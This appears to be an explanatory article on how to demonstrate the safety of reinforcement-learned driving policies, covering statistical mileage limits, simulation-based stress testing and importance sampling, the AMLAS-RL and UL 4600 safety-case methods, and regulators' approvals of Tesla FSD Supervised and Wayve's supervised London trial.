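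Less serious crashes are easier to measure. 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to demonstrate the 2013 rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could avoid most scrapes in car parks and still fail to brake for a stationary truck on a motorway.

### Why retraining puts the earlier miles in doubt

The formula assumes that every mile tests the same policy. Retraining changes the weights throughout the network, so miles driven before retraining tested a different policy from the one now driving the car. Kalra and Paddock warn that statistically verifying a change in performance takes many millions of miles.

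Even a large fleet cannot drive enough miles between frequent updates to test each version adequately. In September 2026, Tesla's European customers were driving more than a million kilometres a day with FSD Supervised, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. At that rate, 272 million miles take more than 14 months. If Tesla released a new version every month, each would cover about 30 million kilometres. With no deaths, this would show only that the death rate was below about 16 per 100 million miles, some 15 times the American average. The result would also apply to the software and a supervising driver together, since the driver may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

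The developer need not discard all the earlier evidence if it can show where the policies differ. Suppose they differ only in situations that make up 1% of all miles. Then 2.7 million miles of such driving without a death would show that these situations contribute fewer than 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven overall. The car would still need to drive 272 million miles on ordinary roads to accumulate that many miles in these situations, but a simulator can produce them one after another.

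For the car-following policy, a network verifier could compare the outputs under the old and new weights for all gaps and speeds. The allowed difference would have to be very small, because small braking errors add up over a drive. Developers can compare versions of a large camera-based model only on the images they have.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic has the same problem as road testing, because nearly all of its miles are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing instead uses an RL agent to look for failures. The driving policy stays fixed while the agent controls the other vehicles, pedestrians or sensor errors. The agent earns reward for causing a crash and loses reward for behaviour that is unlikely in real traffic, so the search favours the most likely crashes.

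A simple traffic model might draw the lead car's acceleration in each second from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m/s². The agent can slow the lead car by 8 m/s by braking at 8 m/s² for one second and then holding the speed for another, or by braking at 4 m/s² for two seconds. The gentler braking is about 55 times as likely in this model. If the car-following policy crashes in both cases, the agent gets more points for the gentler braking, and the engineer learns about the more urgent fault.

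*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep RL found crashes that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs. Some crashes found this way are unavoidable, for example when a pedestrian walks into the side of the car, so engineers have to sort the results by whether the car broke a rule. The method gives them crashes to investigate but no crash rate, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a fault.

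### Making rare events common

Importance sampling estimates a crash rate by simulating dangerous events far more often than they occur on the road, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 drives and the car-following policy crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. These crashes would occur about once in ten million drives, so observing 100 of them without importance sampling would take about a billion simulated drives.

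If the simulator produces the cut-in on every second drive, the policy crashes once in 200 drives, and 20,000 drives are enough for 100 crashes. The cut-in is 50,000 times as frequent in the simulator as on the road, so the tester counts each crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate per drive is 1/200 × 1/50,000, which is again one in ten million.

With many vehicles and long drives, it is difficult to know which events to make more frequent. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to work this out. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the networks learned only from moments that affected safety. They then tested a real automated car, surrounded by simulated vehicles, on a motorway track and an urban track. The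 evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. That speed-up would reduce 272 million miles to between 2,700 and 272,000, although they measured crashes, not deaths.

The correction is only as accurate as the traffic model. If drivers really cut in dangerously once in 10,000 drives and the model assumes once in 100,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, and running more simulations doesn't correct the error. Errors in the vehicle model, such as brakes that respond too quickly, also distort the estimate, but track tests can reveal them. It is much harder to check how often drivers do something that almost never appears in the recordings.

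Concentrating on the wrong events can also be misleading. A simulator that produces mostly cut-ins may almost never produce a lead vehicle that drops its load. Each crash of this kind would then carry a large weight in the estimated crash rate, and a test without any would underestimate that rate.

### Assurance methods from York and UL 4600

Proofs, simulations and road tests support different claims, and a safety case has to connect them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide templates for the machine-learning part of a safety case and a process for producing the evidence. They developed the method at the University of York, where Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, have adapted it to RL. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

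1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the RL component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements for the policy, usually about whole sequences of actions.
3. Set requirements for the simulator and the training situations, and write separate plans for training, internal tests and verification.
4. Train one or more policies, record the design decisions and the reward, and choose the best policy in the internal tests.
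5. Have an independent team verify this policy.
6. Test the policy in the complete vehicle and log any erroneous behaviour.

The third stage differs most from the original method, which produces fixed datasets. An RL policy generates its data as it trains, so the data requirements apply to the simulator instead. For the car-following policy, the simulated gap and speeds should have the same errors as the real sensors' measurements, and the simulated brakes should respond like the real ones. The simulated drives should cover the whole operational design domain and include enough hard braking for the policy to learn from.

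The developers do not see the verification plan, which prevents them from tuning the policy to pass it. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate why this matters with a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The policy passed the internal tests, but the verification team also started the vehicle close to the obstacle:

| Requirement | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | Verification, random start (500) | Verification, start near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
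|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy fails two requirements near the obstacle and that the developers should return to the third stage. The example also has weaknesses that an assessor should look for in a real safety case. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it does not establish a success rate of at least 60%. With 250 trials, the margin is six points, so the 57.6% result may also be due to chance.

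The requirement on unsafe zones limits every mission, but the tests compare an average with the limit. With an average of 15.9 steps, many missions could still be well above 20 steps. The team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials, so the model checking is not independent evidence.

The formal specification also contains a mistake. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas require state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%, so the vehicle would have to hit the obstacle most of the time. The results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text, but in a real safety case, someone other than the developers needs to check the formulas.

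AMLAS covers the learned component. The UL 4600 standard, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists many hazards and topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements during operation to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design, set of tests or acceptable crash rate, so developers can use it for both hand-written and learned controllers.

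### A safety case for the car-following policy

For the car-following policy, the top claim could be that on dry motorways, at up to 30 m/s, the car runs into the vehicle ahead less than once in 100 million miles. Supporting this claim by road testing alone would take 300 million crash-free miles for each version of the policy. The safety case divides the claim into parts, most of which the developer can establish with much less driving. This example assumes the developer has widened the policy's output range so the policy can command braking of 4 m/s² or harder.

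| Sub-claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A car that follows the safe-distance rule does not hit its leader if the rule's assumptions hold | Formal specification and the RSS proof | Strong |
| The policy brakes at 4 m/s² or harder whenever the measured gap is too short | Proof for all gaps and speeds, confirmed with a second verifier | Strong, but only for these weights |
| If the policy does not brake, the safety filter does | Proof of the filter's rule, track tests with a deliberately bad policy | Strong if the filter receives correct measurements |
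| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² within 0.3 seconds | Track measurements with new and worn brakes | Good on dry roads |
| The vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Traffic recordings, brake tests of other vehicles | Moderate |
| The sensors detect every vehicle ahead and stay within their error limits | Labelled recordings, track tests, in-service data | Weak |
| The car notices when it leaves its operational design domain | Tests of the monitors in rain and fog | Weak |
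| The claims remain true after release and after updates | In-service data, new proofs for each version | Depends on the manufacturer's diligence |

The claim that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² is only moderately supported, because some cars can brake at about 9 m/s² on a dry road. Assuming 9 m/s² instead increases the safe distance at 30 m/s from 79.1 to 85.4 metres. The developer can choose the longer gap or use recordings to argue that drivers almost never brake that hard.

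The claim about the sensors is a much bigger problem. Suppose the car encounters a new vehicle ahead once per mile, and the developer allows one crash caused by a missed vehicle per 200 million miles. If every miss leads to a crash, the sensors can miss at most one vehicle in 200 million. Showing this directly would take 600 million encounters without a miss, so the developer still needs an enormous test even after dividing the claim.

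Two separate detection systems could make the claim testable. If the camera misses one vehicle in 20,000 and the radar one in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 200 million encounters. Testers can check the camera's rate with 60,000 encounters without a miss, and the radar's with 30,000. But as with the policy and a separate emergency brake, even a few failures with a common cause would invalidate this calculation. The argument depends on independence, which is much harder to establish than either miss rate.

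Detecting a change in conditions matters because the safe distance depends on the road surface. If a wet patch reduces the car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car ahead is still on dry asphalt, the safe distance at 30 m/s grows from 79.1 to 119.2 metres. A car that detects the wet patch only when it brakes is already 40 metres too close. Engineers can test a rain sensor in many kinds of rain, but they cannot list every surface that might reduce grip.

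After release, the manufacturer can monitor the safety case's assumptions instead of waiting for crashes. For instance, if the filter normally intervenes once per 1,000 miles, an update that doubles the rate would produce about 100 interventions in 50,000 miles instead of about 50, which is clearly more than chance would explain. The manufacturer could also record how often the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² and how often the camera and radar disagree. These records would not reveal a vehicle that both sensors missed, unless the car hit it.

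A large driving model would need a different safety case, because no current verifier can prove the claim about the policy for a model that large. The filter and the statistical tests would have to support the top claim without that proof, and both depend even more on the sensors and the simulator.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised as driver assistance, the best-documented recent approval of a learned driving system. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW compared cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Electrek (2026) also reports more than 13,000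 rides with customers and 4,500 test scenarios on tracks.

This is substantial evidence about how the car behaves in particular situations, but not about rare crashes. At American rates, human drivers would have about two reported crashes and 0.01 deaths in 1.8 million kilometres. RDW says that by June, Dutch customers had driven another 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", but its explanation does not define "relevant". If the phrase means that nobody died, the record supports an upper limit of 20 deaths per 100 million miles, 18 times the American average.

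In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe". Both times, RDW credited the strict monitoring of the driver, so its claims are about the driver and the software together.

The crash statistics behind the comparison are not public, and RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) published *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), which asked RDW for the evidence behind its safety claims. Two months later, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times’ *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled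 regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Gore-Langton’s *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

It is unclear whether Tesla used RL to train the approved version. Tesla's American release notes list an RL training stage, but RDW says the European and American versions are not directly comparable, and it has not publicly discussed how Tesla trained the software. The approval therefore does not show what evidence RDW would want about a reward function or a training simulator.

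RDW treats changes after approval as a safety issue. It requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, and its slides on this type of approval include assessing the impact of software updates. In November, it approved a change that cuts the maximum by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Such a limit is easy to specify and test, unlike a change to the network's weights.

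Twelve EU countries had allowed the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, by late November. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the EU's vehicle committee may vote on it on 15 December 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 member states that together have 65% of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* cites the Danish road authority as saying that if the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too.

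### Wayve's trial in London

The British company Wayve is developing an automated driving system, but its London service still needs a person at the wheel. Uber customers have been able to ride in its cars since September 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, allowed a one-year trial with no more than 15 cars. The cars have ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a driver. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Britain has had a separate permit for driverless services since May, but that Wayve has not used it.

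In their announcement, Wayve and Uber describe an inspection of the vehicles against Transport for London's standards and refer to the government's code of practice for trials. They give no crash rates or safety case. They write that the system "learns from experience like a human driver" but do not name RL as a training method.

The private hire licences are for supervised robotaxis and do not establish that the software can drive safely alone. Wayve plans to offer driverless rides later in Nissan vehicles, and those rides will need further approvals, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*. Those approvals will be much better evidence of what British authorities expect from a learned system. Wayve can prepare for them by recording when drivers intervene during the supervised trial. It would then have to work out in simulation which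 interventions prevented a crash, and that result would again depend on the simulator's credibility.

### Flexible argument or the manufacturer's own verdict?

Supporters of safety cases can point out that no authority could write a complete list of tests for systems that change this quickly. Developers would also be tempted to train their policies to pass a fixed list. A safety case lets the developer use a proof for a small car-following policy, and a filter with statistical tests for a large model. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so an assessor who doubts that lead vehicles never brake harder than 8 m/s² can challenge that number without understanding the network. The UN rules of June 2026 take this approach.

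Critics object that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the evidence and often the simulator, and has a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. A developer who spends years building an argument that a car is safe may not look hard for evidence against it. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged national ministers in June not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered ETSC's questions. Confidentiality makes the problem worse because it prevents outside researchers from reading the argument and finding errors in it.

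RDW ran its own tests and reviewed Tesla's data rather than simply accepting the company's account, which partly answers the objection. France has gone further. Engineers at the French testing organisation UTAC are evaluating two Teslas themselves, according to Clubic. Two cars are too few to give a meaningful crash rate, but they can reveal faults that occur often. For example, a Brussels pedestrian association recorded speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. It needed only a car and a clear rule, not access to Tesla's data or the network.

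The objection is stronger for rare failures, which outsiders cannot find by driving a few cars. The manufacturer usually has the only large dataset and the only detailed simulator. Tesla reports that its European drivers had 4.1 times fewer crashes with the system than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres, but no independent body has audited the figures, according to Clubic. Drivers may use the system mostly on easier roads, which would make it look safer than it is. To check the comparison, an auditor would need the crash records, the road type for each kilometre and the software version in use.

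A safety case is therefore a reasonable basis for approving a learned policy if people independent of the developer can test the case's weakest claims. For the car-following policy, they would need the weights to repeat the proof, the simulator to run their own searches, and the raw sensor recordings to count missed vehicles. A manufacturer could give these materials to an authority in confidence and still publish the claims, the assumptions and the result of each test.
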